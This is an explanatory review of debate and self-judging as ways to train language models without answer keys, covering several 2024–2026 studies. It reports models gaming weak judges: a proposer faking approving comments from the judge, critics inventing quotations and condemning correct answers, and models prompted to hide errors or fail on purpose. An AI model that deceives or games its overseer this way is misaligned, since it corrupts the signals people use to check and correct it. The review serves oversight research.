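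He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that such rewards only strengthen what the model already tends to say, which helps while its confident answers are mostly right. They found the same rise and fall with several rewards based on agreement or confidence, but training on a small set of problems avoided the collapse. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why the number of problems matters. Different problems share the model's weights, so a push towards one answer can spread between them and grow. Removing this shared push prevented collapse in a small model. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), however, it is still unsettled when training without answer keys works.

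### When answers are easy to check

Self-judging has worked better on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. In Countdown, the player must combine given numbers to reach a target, and the judge only has to do the arithmetic. He et al. trained models on this game using the models' own verdicts as rewards. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the player tried to exploit them, but then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. This partly contradicts Zhou, since the player could have exploited the judge throughout and still learned the task. However, one model succeeded with only one of the two judging prompts tested.

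Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, also found that the wording of the judging prompt mattered. They kept the judge frozen and showed it only the final answer, so the player couldn't add a persuasive explanation. In Countdown, the player still learned to exploit three of the four prompts. With the most explicit prompt, it improved by about 20 percent, as much as it did when a program checked the answers.

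They then trained a model to solve integrals, with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o could solve only 42 percent of the test problems itself, while the model improved from 50 percent to 67 percent with training. An integral can be checked by differentiating it, so the judge didn't need to be the better solver. But checking the final number in a grade-school word problem usually means solving the problem again.

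## Training debaters against a fixed, weaker judge

When a player trains only on a judge's verdicts, nobody points out the errors the judge misses. Debate adds a critic to point them out, but the critic also trains on the verdicts, so it can also learn to cause wrong verdicts.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had two copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, debate multiple-choice questions about short stories. One copy was assigned the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Both could read the story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, saw only the parts of it they quoted. Each debater gave two speeches at the same time as its opponent, so neither had the last word.

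Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters by sampling two versions of each speech, estimating which would leave the judge more confident in the speaker's side, and making that version more likely. The trained debaters won 67 percent of debates against other versions of the model, compared with 31 percent before this stage of training. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4 percentage points, although the training did not reward accuracy. A 2023 attempt at Anthropic had found no significant improvement. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a "consultant", which argued for one side with no opponent. It learned to persuade the judge more often, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

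The judge was right 68 percent of the time after reading one consultant, 75 percent after reading two who argued opposite sides without seeing each other's speeches, and 77 percent after a debate. Most of the benefit therefore came from reading both sides, and refuting the opponent seems to have added little. Having an opponent during training did change the speeches, though. The debaters came to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself. The debaters' win rates with the trained judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge. For the consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that some of their methods worked mainly on the judge they had trained against.

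When debaters are assigned sides, their roles are symmetrical, so the honest and the dishonest debater can both use any trick that works on the judge. Training can't improve the answers, because the debaters don't choose them. In two studies from 2026, a proposer chooses an answer to a mathematics problem and a critic attacks it. Training can improve the answers in this setup, but a trick that makes the judge reject an answer helps only the critic.

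### Critics that condemned correct answers

Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B for both debaters and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the frozen judge. The debaters worked on problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard set of competition questions. The shorter debate format ended with the critique, and the longer one added a reply from the proposer and a closing statement from the critic. For comparison, they trained one proposer on the judge's verdict with no critic, and another on the true answers.

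The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate formats did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the true answers. This evidence is preliminary, because each result comes from a single random seed and the researchers had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for training without a critic. When they also used Qwen3-30B as the judge, the four methods gave similar results, because that judge's verdicts were almost perfect at the start and a critic could do little to improve them.

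Meanwhile, in the longer format with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to call every proposal incomplete or inadequate in harsh, emotive language. It also learned to begin by agreeing that the proposal looked correct and then condemn it in the closing statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same approach misled the stronger judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

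The proposer kept improving even though the judge rejected so many of its correct answers, because training depends on how the rewards for different answers compare. If the judge accepted 20 percent of correct answers and 5 percent of wrong ones, to use invented figures, a correct answer would still earn 0.15 more on average, so training would still favour it. That difference is much smaller than the 0.7 in the earlier example, and it would disappear if the critic learned to make the judge reject everything.

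Wells and colleagues suggest that a dishonest critic may therefore be acceptable if developers care only about the proposals. Kenton and colleagues take a similar view in a post about the second study. They would discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer, so they compare the critic to a lawyer who makes the strongest possible case regardless of the truth. The comparison works only while the judge can tell a strong case from a weak one.

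Wells and colleagues blame the false rejections on the critic being rewarded for every rejection and moving last. The second study provides some evidence on these two proposed causes.

### A proposer alone with the judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used more capable models and harder problems, like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. One model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles. The frozen judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 67 percent of the validation problems on its own. The proposer began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

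Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments into its solutions, written as if the judge or an opponent had already checked and approved the work. These comments appeared in about 90 percent of solutions when training was 30 percent complete, and in almost all of them by 60 percent. The proposer also used authoritative language, took shortcuts in the mathematics and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Because the judge was fixed, the proposer's text must have caused this change.

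In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the letters that remain after lunch, given that letter 8 was typed before lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always remains and comes first, and that any of the other seven may remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. It then made up approving comments from the critic and the judge, including "Bob can't find flaws", though this version of the game had no player named Bob.

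The real judge repeated the argument and accepted it. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 might already have been typed, or might arrive after lunch when some of the others are finished. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can go in any of k + 1 places or be absent, and adding k + 2 over all possible sets of remaining letters gives 704. A critic could have pointed out this gap in one sentence.

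### How much the critic helped

Under debate, the proposer stopped impersonating the judge, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The judge's agreement with the true answers, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, remained stable for much longer than it did without a critic. These were the highest accuracies on problems outside the training set:

| What the proposer trained on | Runs | Peak accuracy |
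|---|---|---|
| The judge's verdict, without a critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict after a debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the other two methods, or about 45 percent of the gap. The size of that gap is uncertain because only one run used the true answers. Of the four debate runs, three had different word limits for the critic and the fourth had a different prompt, but the researchers pooled all four because their training curves and peaks were similar.

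From the pooled results, Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 percent probability that debate has the higher peak. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. A hard problem tends to defeat all of them. Suppose the proposer made eight attempts at each problem and their results had a correlation of 0.5. The data would then carry only as much information as 1 / (1 + 7 × 0.5), or 22 percent, of the same number of independent attempts. The probability would fall to about 92 percent. (The number of attempts and the correlation are invented.)

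After the peak, accuracy declined without a critic as training continued, but levelled off under debate. This difference matters more in practice because a developer whose task has no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. A method that keeps its gains is therefore safer than one the developer has to stop at the right moment.

Part of this stability might come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, so the proposer had fewer chances to find exploits in the same number of steps. A run without a critic at the same low rate would show how much this matters. However, both players stopped making consistent progress well before training ended. When the researchers matched earlier and later versions of each role against each other, the critic improved for roughly the first 25 percent of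 training and the proposer for about the first 40 percent. After that, the players did not cycle through the same strategies.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

Kenton and colleagues got stable results only after they stopped the critic from winning simply by writing more. In early runs without a word limit, according to the post, the proposer's accuracy collapsed. They then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew with each extra word. The limit applied only to what the judge would read, so the critic could still reason privately for as long as it needed.

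Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Instead, it pointed out steps the proposer had skipped or complained about ambiguities in the question, such as whether a number had to be real. The complaints sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority. When given 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

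In one debate, a critique of fewer than 100 words helped the judge catch a wrong answer. The problem was to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. The proposer found a lower limit for one of the quantities involved and assumed that the numbers could reach it, which gave about 15.86. The critic objected that they couldn't. The judge checked this claim and rejected the answer. It also tried to solve the problem but didn't find the true minimum, about 15.97, so it probably needed the critic's help.

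In another debate, the proposer correctly found when three logarithms form a geometric sequence. The critic claimed that the proposer had mishandled the case where the first term is zero. The judge redid the algebra, found no error and accepted the answer. It could dismiss this false criticism because the steps were easy to check. Kenton and colleagues expect one to be much harder to dismiss on a subjective task, where the judge has nothing to recalculate.

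The 150-word limit is also too short to explain some errors. The judge's instructions make this worse, because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, not whether the reasoning is sound. A proposer can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, so even after the critic exposes a flaw, the judge may have to solve the whole problem to find out whether the answer is wrong. The theory of debate assumes the judge has the easier task of settling one small disagreement.

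### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Wells and colleagues emphasise that debate made the judge less reliable, while Kenton and colleagues emphasise that it kept the judge reliable. Their experiments differ in several ways:

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | The two hardest levels of MATH | Similar to a harder school competition |
| Proposer before training | Already solved most problems | Solved slightly under two thirds |
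| Debaters | Qwen3-30B | Similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Limit on each critique | 768 tokens, a little under 600 words | 50 to 150 words |
| Debate runs | One for each format and judge | Four |
| Main change in the judge | Rejected more correct answers | Stayed reliable for longer than without a critic |

Kenton and colleagues think the main reason is that the MATH problems were too easy. The untrained Qwen model could already solve most of them and judge most solutions correctly, so Wells and colleagues had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. The Gemini model still had to learn both to solve its problems and to criticise solutions. Kenton and colleagues also trained all of its weights.

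The earlier arithmetic supports this explanation. An accurate proposer gives few wrong answers for the judge to accept by mistake, so training without a critic is fairly safe. Debate therefore had less exploitation to prevent in Wells and colleagues' experiments, which may be why accuracy rose even in their run without a critic. Their runs also lasted only about 100 steps, which may not have been long enough for a collapse.

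By the same arithmetic, a critic is more dangerous when its proposer is accurate. But harder problems can't be the whole explanation, because they don't remove the critic's incentive to exploit the judge. With the judge in that example, even when the proposer is right 70 percent of the time, the critic could gain about ten times as much from false rejections as from honest criticism. In the runs without a word limit, the Gemini critic did exploit the judge on these same problems.

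The word limit is therefore probably the most important difference. The Qwen critic was allowed about four times as many words as the Gemini critic's highest limit, and about eight times as many in the longer format, where it spoke twice. But a critic can still be harsh or dishonest within a word limit, so the judge must also be capable enough to recognize unfair criticism. Kenton and colleagues' judge reasoned at length and was warned that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions.

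The studies also measured the judge differently. Wells and colleagues tracked its accuracy and its false rejection rate. If 90 percent of answers are correct, a rise of 50 points in the false rejection rate lowers accuracy by 45 points, while the same rise in the false acceptance rate lowers it by only 5. Accuracy would therefore have shown a critic's exploitation much more clearly than a proposer's. Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews coefficient, which responds to both kinds of error.

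### A weaker judge and an extra turn

Kenton and colleagues next weakened their judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then solve few of the problems on its own and had to rely on the debaters. They compared three setups, one with no critic, one in which the critic had the last word, and a longer debate in which the proposer could answer the critique.

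Exploitation began sooner with the weaker judge, but each extra turn helped. The judge's agreement with the true answers held up best with a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst without a critic. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, it nearly matched the accuracy reached with the ordinary judge and a single critique. In preliminary runs, adding a rebuttal did not help the ordinary judge, perhaps because it was already performing well.

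In debates with a rebuttal, the weak judge's agreement with the truth started lower than the ordinary judge's in debates without one, but it declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's rate of decline may matter more than its starting quality for preserving the proposer's accuracy. A judge that makes many errors from the start still slows the proposer's learning, but one that keeps getting worse can undo it.

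The transcripts are less encouraging than these results. When the critic had the last word, it mostly bluffed, and the weak judge easily believed it. The critic invented direct quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and added bold text and capitals for emphasis. Its valid criticisms were almost always about copying mistakes.

When given a rebuttal, the proposer answered in the same style and accused the critic of misrepresenting it. Yet the judge began to pay more attention to the mathematics. In one debate, the proposer correctly solved a problem about powers. The critic told the judge to look carefully at a derivative but didn't identify an error in it. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard and explained what it showed. The judge checked the final numbers and accepted the answer.

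One explanation is that a false quotation persuades the judge only until someone challenges it. A rebuttal gives the weak judge a reason to look at the original solution again, even if both players are trying to persuade it by any means. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found no benefit from rebuttals in debates between untrained models, possibly because an untrained critic hasn't learned to bluff and so leaves less for the proposer to correct.

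### Is the last word to blame?

If the critic can exploit the judge because it speaks last, giving the proposer the last word should reduce false rejections. The weak judge's results fit this prediction, as does the Qwen critic's habit of agreeing first and attacking in its closing statement. The proposer had a turn to reply in that format, but the attack came after it, so a rebuttal apparently protects the proposer only if no new attack can follow.

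The Google DeepMind team also thinks move order matters, but the post attributes the critic's advantage to seeing the solution before choosing an attack, which is slightly different from having the last word. In a three-turn debate, a critic who speaks second can still adapt its attack to the solution, but the proposer can then adapt its rebuttal to the attack.

The ordinary judge is a counterexample to the strongest form of this explanation. Its critic also spoke last, yet the judge stayed reliable for most of training, and adding a rebuttal made no difference. The effect of the last word must therefore depend on what the critic can do with it. A critic with hundreds of words, or one facing a judge who can't check its claims, can exploit the last word far more than a critic with 100 words and a careful judge.

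Even for the weak judge, the two debate formats differ in more than the order of speakers. The rebuttal gives the judge more text from a model that is better at mathematics, which could help whoever speaks last. Training also divides each batch among the turns, so the critic's share falls from a half to a third when the proposer has two turns. The critic may therefore be slower to learn to exploit the judge. Finally, the judge has instructions to ignore who spoke last in the longer debate, but not in the shorter one.

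A proposer that speaks last could also learn to make the judge accept wrong answers, just as the critic learned to make it reject correct ones, and the proposer's language did become more aggressive. The improved coefficient rules out a large overall loss, but a fall in false rejections could hide a smaller rise in false acceptances. Separate error rates would show whether the rebuttal made the judge harder to exploit or partly shifted the advantage from the critic to the proposer.

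### When the reward conflicts with the prompt

The other cause that Wells and colleagues named was the critic's reward. Telling the critic to be honest did not fix the problem. Kenton and colleagues' usual prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker", told it to confirm correct solutions, and described misleading the judge as a direct failure of its role. Another prompt asked for the strongest evidence against the solution and told the critic not to say that it was correct. Under both prompts, the critic ended up attacking almost everything and quibbling when it found no real flaw. The reward was the same in both cases and mattered more than the wording.

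The reward could also override bad instructions. In another experiment, the prompt told the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. At first it obeyed, often clumsily. One solution contained the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". But as training continued, the proposer abandoned the instruction and solved the problems properly. Its peak accuracy was similar to that of a proposer with the ordinary prompt, both with and without a critic. Kenton and colleagues think solving the problem was the easier way to win.

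The result was different for a critic instructed to mislead the judge by attacking correct answers and defending wrong ones. Training discouraged only defending wrong answers, because attacking correct ones was already rewarded. With the weak judge, the critic kept claiming nonexistent arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge performed worse than with an ordinary critic. The proposer still reached about the same peak accuracy, which is further evidence that it can learn from a debate with a dishonest critic.

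Rewards may take much longer to override a prompt that applies only to some questions. Brown, Kirch and colleagues used the same Qwen model as Wells and colleagues, but first taught it to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly on every topic. They then trained it in debate, with a prompt telling both players to keep failing on health questions, about 14 percent of the total, and to answer normally on everything else. Accuracy recovered well on the other topics but slowly on health, and longer debates slowed recovery further.

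The judge usually penalised the players' attempts to fail, so they were not outwitting it. The prompt seemed to stop what they learned on other topics from carrying over to health questions. When health questions made up half of the training, both groups recovered at the same rate. When the researchers removed the prompt, training on the other topics alone restored accuracy on health almost completely. Kenton and colleagues gave their misleading prompt for every problem, so the reward worked against it throughout training. A model that misbehaved only on rare questions would be a harder test.

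A weak judge can also preserve a flaw in the critic. In a separate experiment, Brown and colleagues first taught a critic to accept false claims about health, then trained only the critic. The less often the judge penalised it for accepting these claims, the more slowly it recovered. With a judge that penalised it every time, the critic's detection of false health claims rose from 8 percent to about 74 percent after 6,380 steps and was still rising. A proposer facing such a critic would more easily get false claims accepted.

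### Remedies that failed

Kenton and colleagues also tried to protect the judge without using a critic. In one version, the judge read two solutions to the same problem and chose the better one. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would make a wrong one less convincing, but the proposer exploited the judge faster than when the judge read one solution at a time.

Some simple arithmetic suggests why. If the proposer is right 70 percent of the time, two independent solutions will be both correct or both wrong in 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 percent, of cases. For two attempts at the same problem the share is higher, because both tend to succeed on easy problems and fail on hard ones. In all these cases the judge still has to choose a winner, and it can't do so by correctness. The reward then goes to whichever solution looks better, so the proposer receives regular practice in looking good. (This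 calculation is original.)

The researchers also had the proposer write its solution in short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than with ordinary solutions. They suspect the format took effort away from the mathematics. This is a concern for theories of debate that rely on breaking an argument into small claims, because a judge can approve every step and still miss a flaw in the whole argument.

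Two changes to the debate itself gave results similar to or worse than training without a critic: allowing draws, which should have spared the critic from attacking correct answers, and using a critic that was not trained along with the proposer. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn during the game, although best-of-N experiments suggest that optimising the critic adds little.

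### Paying the critic for the truth

A more direct remedy is to reward the critic for correct verdicts instead of rejections. Kenton and colleagues tested this with a frozen proposer and the true answers. They trained one critic to say whether each solution was correct, and it learned to do so reasonably well, including on new problems. They rewarded another for convincing the frozen judge of the right verdict, whether by supporting or attacking the solution, and its reward rose, but slowly.

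The first critic's success suggests that the model could learn to recognise errors, so the difficulty lay mostly in persuading the judge. Kenton and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The judge may stick too closely to its initial judgment, or its verdicts may vary too much for the critic to learn which arguments work. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and the two critics' rewards aren't directly comparable because their tasks differ.

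A critic that is rewarded for every rejection will probably find general tricks for fooling the judge first, because the judge's weaknesses vary less from problem to problem than the errors in solutions do. Rewarding the critic for accuracy instead removes its incentive to use those tricks on correct answers, but it doesn't make honest arguments easier to find or the judge more likely to accept them.

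It also requires an answer key, which the tasks that most need debate don't have. Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing criticism that the proposer can show to be false, which wouldn't require an answer key. But someone would have to decide whether the proposer had really shown it, and if the same judge decided, the proposer could learn to make honest criticism look false.

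## Experiments that change one part of the debate at a time

In a training run, both players change at once, so it is hard to tell which change made the judge better or worse. Some researchers instead vary one part of the debate at a time, without training the models. They can select more strictly among one player's messages, add or remove a turn, or show the same transcripts to a different judge.

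Several of these studies use best-of-N selection instead of training. It takes little compute and is repeatable, but it can't move the players very far from their original behavior. Keeping the best of ten messages makes a trick at most ten times as common as it was in the untrained model. A critic that invents a quotation in one critique out of 1,000 would do so in at most 1 percent of the selected ones. Training has no such limit, because each update makes a rewarded trick more common in the next batch, and a trick learned on one problem can spread to others, as the fake approving comments by Kenton and colleagues' proposer did. Best-of-N can reveal that a judge is easy to exploit, but a judge that withstands it may still fail in a long training run.

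### Persuasive debaters and hidden text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had pairs of models debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Language model judges chose the right answer 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent when they saw only the question and the two possible answers. Human judges chose it 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent.

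The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive by sampling up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model predicted the judge would prefer. This kind of selection made the judge more accurate in debates but less accurate when a single adviser argued for an assigned answer. Persuasiveness therefore helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one, at least on a task where the judge could trust the quotations.

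Much of the benefit may have come from the debaters giving the judge text it lacked. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested nine tasks, including mathematics and logic questions on which the judge had all the information the debaters had. On those questions, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering alone. Extra turns and best-of-N selection had little effect. When a model could choose which answer to defend, a judge hearing only that model believed it about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge much less likely to accept a wrong choice.

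In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debates affected the model judges differently even when the judges were not instructed to hold particular beliefs. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, although the fall was not statistically significant.

### How nested best-of-N works

Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026) wanted to select among each player's messages separately. They note that Khan's team used a placeholder for the opponent's turn when choosing arguments, and that the other 2024 study let a model pick whichever argument seemed most persuasive. Gould and Martin's team instead built the whole tree of possible exchanges. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals of each critique, at a cost of about $500.

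A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each exchange by answering "yes" or "no" to whether the proposer was correct. The score was the probability it gave to "yes", divided by its total probability for "yes" and "no". The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about coloured grids) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean). The researchers chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly in 5 to 60 percent of its attempts.

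The calculation starts with the critic and works back to the proposer. Here is an invented example with three answers and two critiques of each:

| Answer | Score without a critique | Score after critique 1 | Score after critique 2 | Average | Best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| B (wrong) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| C (correct) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

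Best-of-n draws n answers at random from a pool of N, allowing repeats, and keeps the one with the highest score. If an answer ranks r-th from the bottom, the chance of keeping it is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With three answers and two draws, the chance of being selected is 5/9 for the highest-scoring answer, 3/9 for the middle one and 1/9 for the lowest. A random choice from the table is correct two thirds of the time. If the proposer selects against the judge alone, B has the highest score, and the chance of a correct answer falls to 4/9.

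An ordinary critic picks a critique at random, so each answer gets its average score. A now ranks first, B second and C third, and accuracy returns to 67 percent. A best-of-2 critic draws two critiques and keeps the one that lowers the score more, so it uses the more damaging critique three quarters of the time. B's score falls to 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, so B ranks last and accuracy rises to 89 percent.

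Proposer accuracy here depends only on how the scores rank the answers. A critic that lowered every score by the same amount would not change the accuracy, even if the judge then rejected every correct answer. Proposer accuracy is therefore a good way to detect a proposer that exploits the judge, but it can miss a critic that does so.

### Selecting harder on each side

When the Arcadia researchers used the judge alone to select answers to the programming problems, stricter selection increased the judge's approval but made the answers less accurate. The untrained model already wrote some wrong answers that the judge rated highly, and selection favoured them. On the grid puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

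Adding a critic reduced exploitation on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. The judge approved fewer answers, and the selected answers were more accurate. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no clear difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the programming problems, it seemed to help slightly when combined with a rebuttal and strict selection among answers, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

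The results behind that average varied by question. On five of the ten programming problems, stricter selection among critiques helped because the most damaging ones contained a numerical counterexample. One problem asked how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point on a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the sample answer. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases and concluded that the formula matched them, which left the judge's score at 0.59. A strong critique showed that for a star with two arms of length one, the formula gives 6 steps when the answer should be 4, and the judge's score fell to zero.

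The critic was right that the formula fails, but the correct answer is 5. The first step reaches one end, and each later attempt to reach the other end takes two steps and succeeds half the time, so the expected total is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. (This check is original to this report.) Selection favors whatever the judge believes, and here a miscalculation led the judge to the right verdict. On another problem, even the strongest critique contained no counterexample, and stronger selection among critiques lowered accuracy.

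Letting the proposer give a rebuttal raised accuracy on the programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where it also raised the proposer's win rate more than on the other two tasks. Giving the proposer the last word carries this risk because the prompt forbade it to concede, so it had to defend broken proofs as well as sound ones, and the judge could not run them through Lean. Extra text alone doesn't explain the gains on the programming problems and grid puzzles. When Sonnet could think for as long as the longest debate before answering, it still did worse on those two tasks than with a debate, though on the Lean proofs the extra thinking helped more than debate did.

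The general pattern held with other judges and debaters, and on another 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet sometimes got wrong. But the samples were small, and the debaters had no private reasoning during the debates. Without it, critics often raised several false objections before finding a real error, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

### When a critique improves the judge's verdicts

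Elasky and colleagues studied how well a judge labels answers as correct or wrong, which is closer to what a training reward requires. Their critic could agree with the proposer. They compared four formats: the answer alone, the answer with the proposer's defence, the answer with one critique, and a full debate with rebuttals from both sides.

Their measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong answers. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) for correct answers and 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) for wrong answers. The judge from the invented batch of 100 answers scores 0.885 and 0.821, for an average of 0.85. A judge that accepted everything in that batch would score 0.75 and 0, for an average of 0.375, although 60 percent of its verdicts would be right.

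The original paper covers five pairs of models on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles. *When does debate help a weak judge?* adds three pairs on mathematics:

| Task | Debater / judge | Answer alone | With defence | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
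| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

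Full debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over the proposer's defence alone for four pairs, and by about 6 points for gpt-oss on mathematics. The other three pairs showed no reliable gain. The puzzle results are less precise because there were only 120 puzzles. For the Gemini pair, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 6 to 23 points.

The proposer's defence is an easy baseline to beat because it can mislead the judge. On mathematics, it lowered all three judges' scores by 7 to 11 points. The first column is a more relevant baseline, because training without a critic usually shows the judge only the solution. Compared with that baseline, gpt-oss gained nothing on mathematics, and the larger Qwen pair gained 5 points instead of 15.5.

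A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 might favour debate because it gives higher scores to judges that accept and reject in more balanced proportions. The researchers replied that accuracy also rose, by 8 to 11 points for the three pairs that gained in the original paper and by 2.5 and 5 points for the two that gained on mathematics. These increases were statistically significant, so the choice of measure affects the size of the gains but does not account for them.

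### The gap between critic and judge

Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for debate to help. The critic must classify answers better than the judge does, and the judge must check the critic's claims. In the original paper, the two pairs that gained nothing from debate were the gpt-oss pair, where the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and the smaller Qwen pair, where it was only 0.7 points better. Every debater was better at checking answers than at finding them, so that alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

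Checking was measured as the share of correct verdicts that showed signs the judge had worked through the answer itself. In the three pairs that gained, that share was 78 to 100 percent, with or without a critic. For the gpt-oss judge, it was 67 to 82 percent without a critic and only 16 to 31 percent with one. For the smaller Qwen judge, it fell from 61–67 percent without a critic to 25–53 percent with one.

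Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so these comparisons can't separate their effects. The evidence for the second condition is also mixed. The larger Qwen judge nearly always checked the answer in the reviewed debates about code. Yet its recall, apparently the share of correct answers it accepted, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that difference may arise because critics make more mistakes on harder questions. But *When does debate help a weak judge?* suggests that judges mostly just accept a better classifier's verdicts.

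Changing the judge gives stronger support to the first condition. Elasky and colleagues showed the larger Qwen pair's code transcripts to a judge as large as the debaters. With the answer alone, this judge scored 0.801, compared with 0.661 for the smaller judge. After a full debate, the two judges scored almost the same. The full debate's gain over the proposer's defence shrank from 14 points to 3.3. The critic had less to contribute because the larger judge could find more of the errors itself.

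The wording of the judge's instructions also affected the results. Under the original prompt, the judge had to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example. With a simpler prompt, the smaller judge did better without a critic than it had under the original prompt, and the gain from debate fell from 14 points to 7.3. With both the larger judge and the simpler prompt, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. But the simpler prompt made the gpt-oss judge worse, partly because more of its verdicts were malformed.

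Because the critic was free to agree, it could also correct false rejections. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected too many correct answers when it saw the answer alone. A single critique raised its acceptance of correct answers by 33 points and of wrong answers by 8.5 points. A critic rewarded for every rejection would have no incentive to correct a judge like this. For the larger Qwen pair on code, a critique lowered the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 35 points and barely changed its acceptance of correct ones. The same commenter objected that letting the critic agree makes the game assisted grading rather than adversarial debate, and the researchers accepted that it is not adversarial.

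Errors in the answer key can look like exploitation. In earlier experiments on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, the judge accepted 90 percent of answers marked wrong after a debate, compared with 30 percent when it saw the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues traced much of this to the benchmark and found flaws in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One test required a program to produce three files with the same name in one folder, which is impossible. Both debaters wrote sensible programs, and the judge accepted them, but the test marked them wrong.

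### Why the studies disagree about rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues found no measurable difference when they removed rebuttals. In the three pairs that gained in the original paper, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Arcadia's rebuttals helped on two tasks and hurt on the third. In the 2026 training experiments, a rebuttal helped the weakened judge but not the ordinary one.

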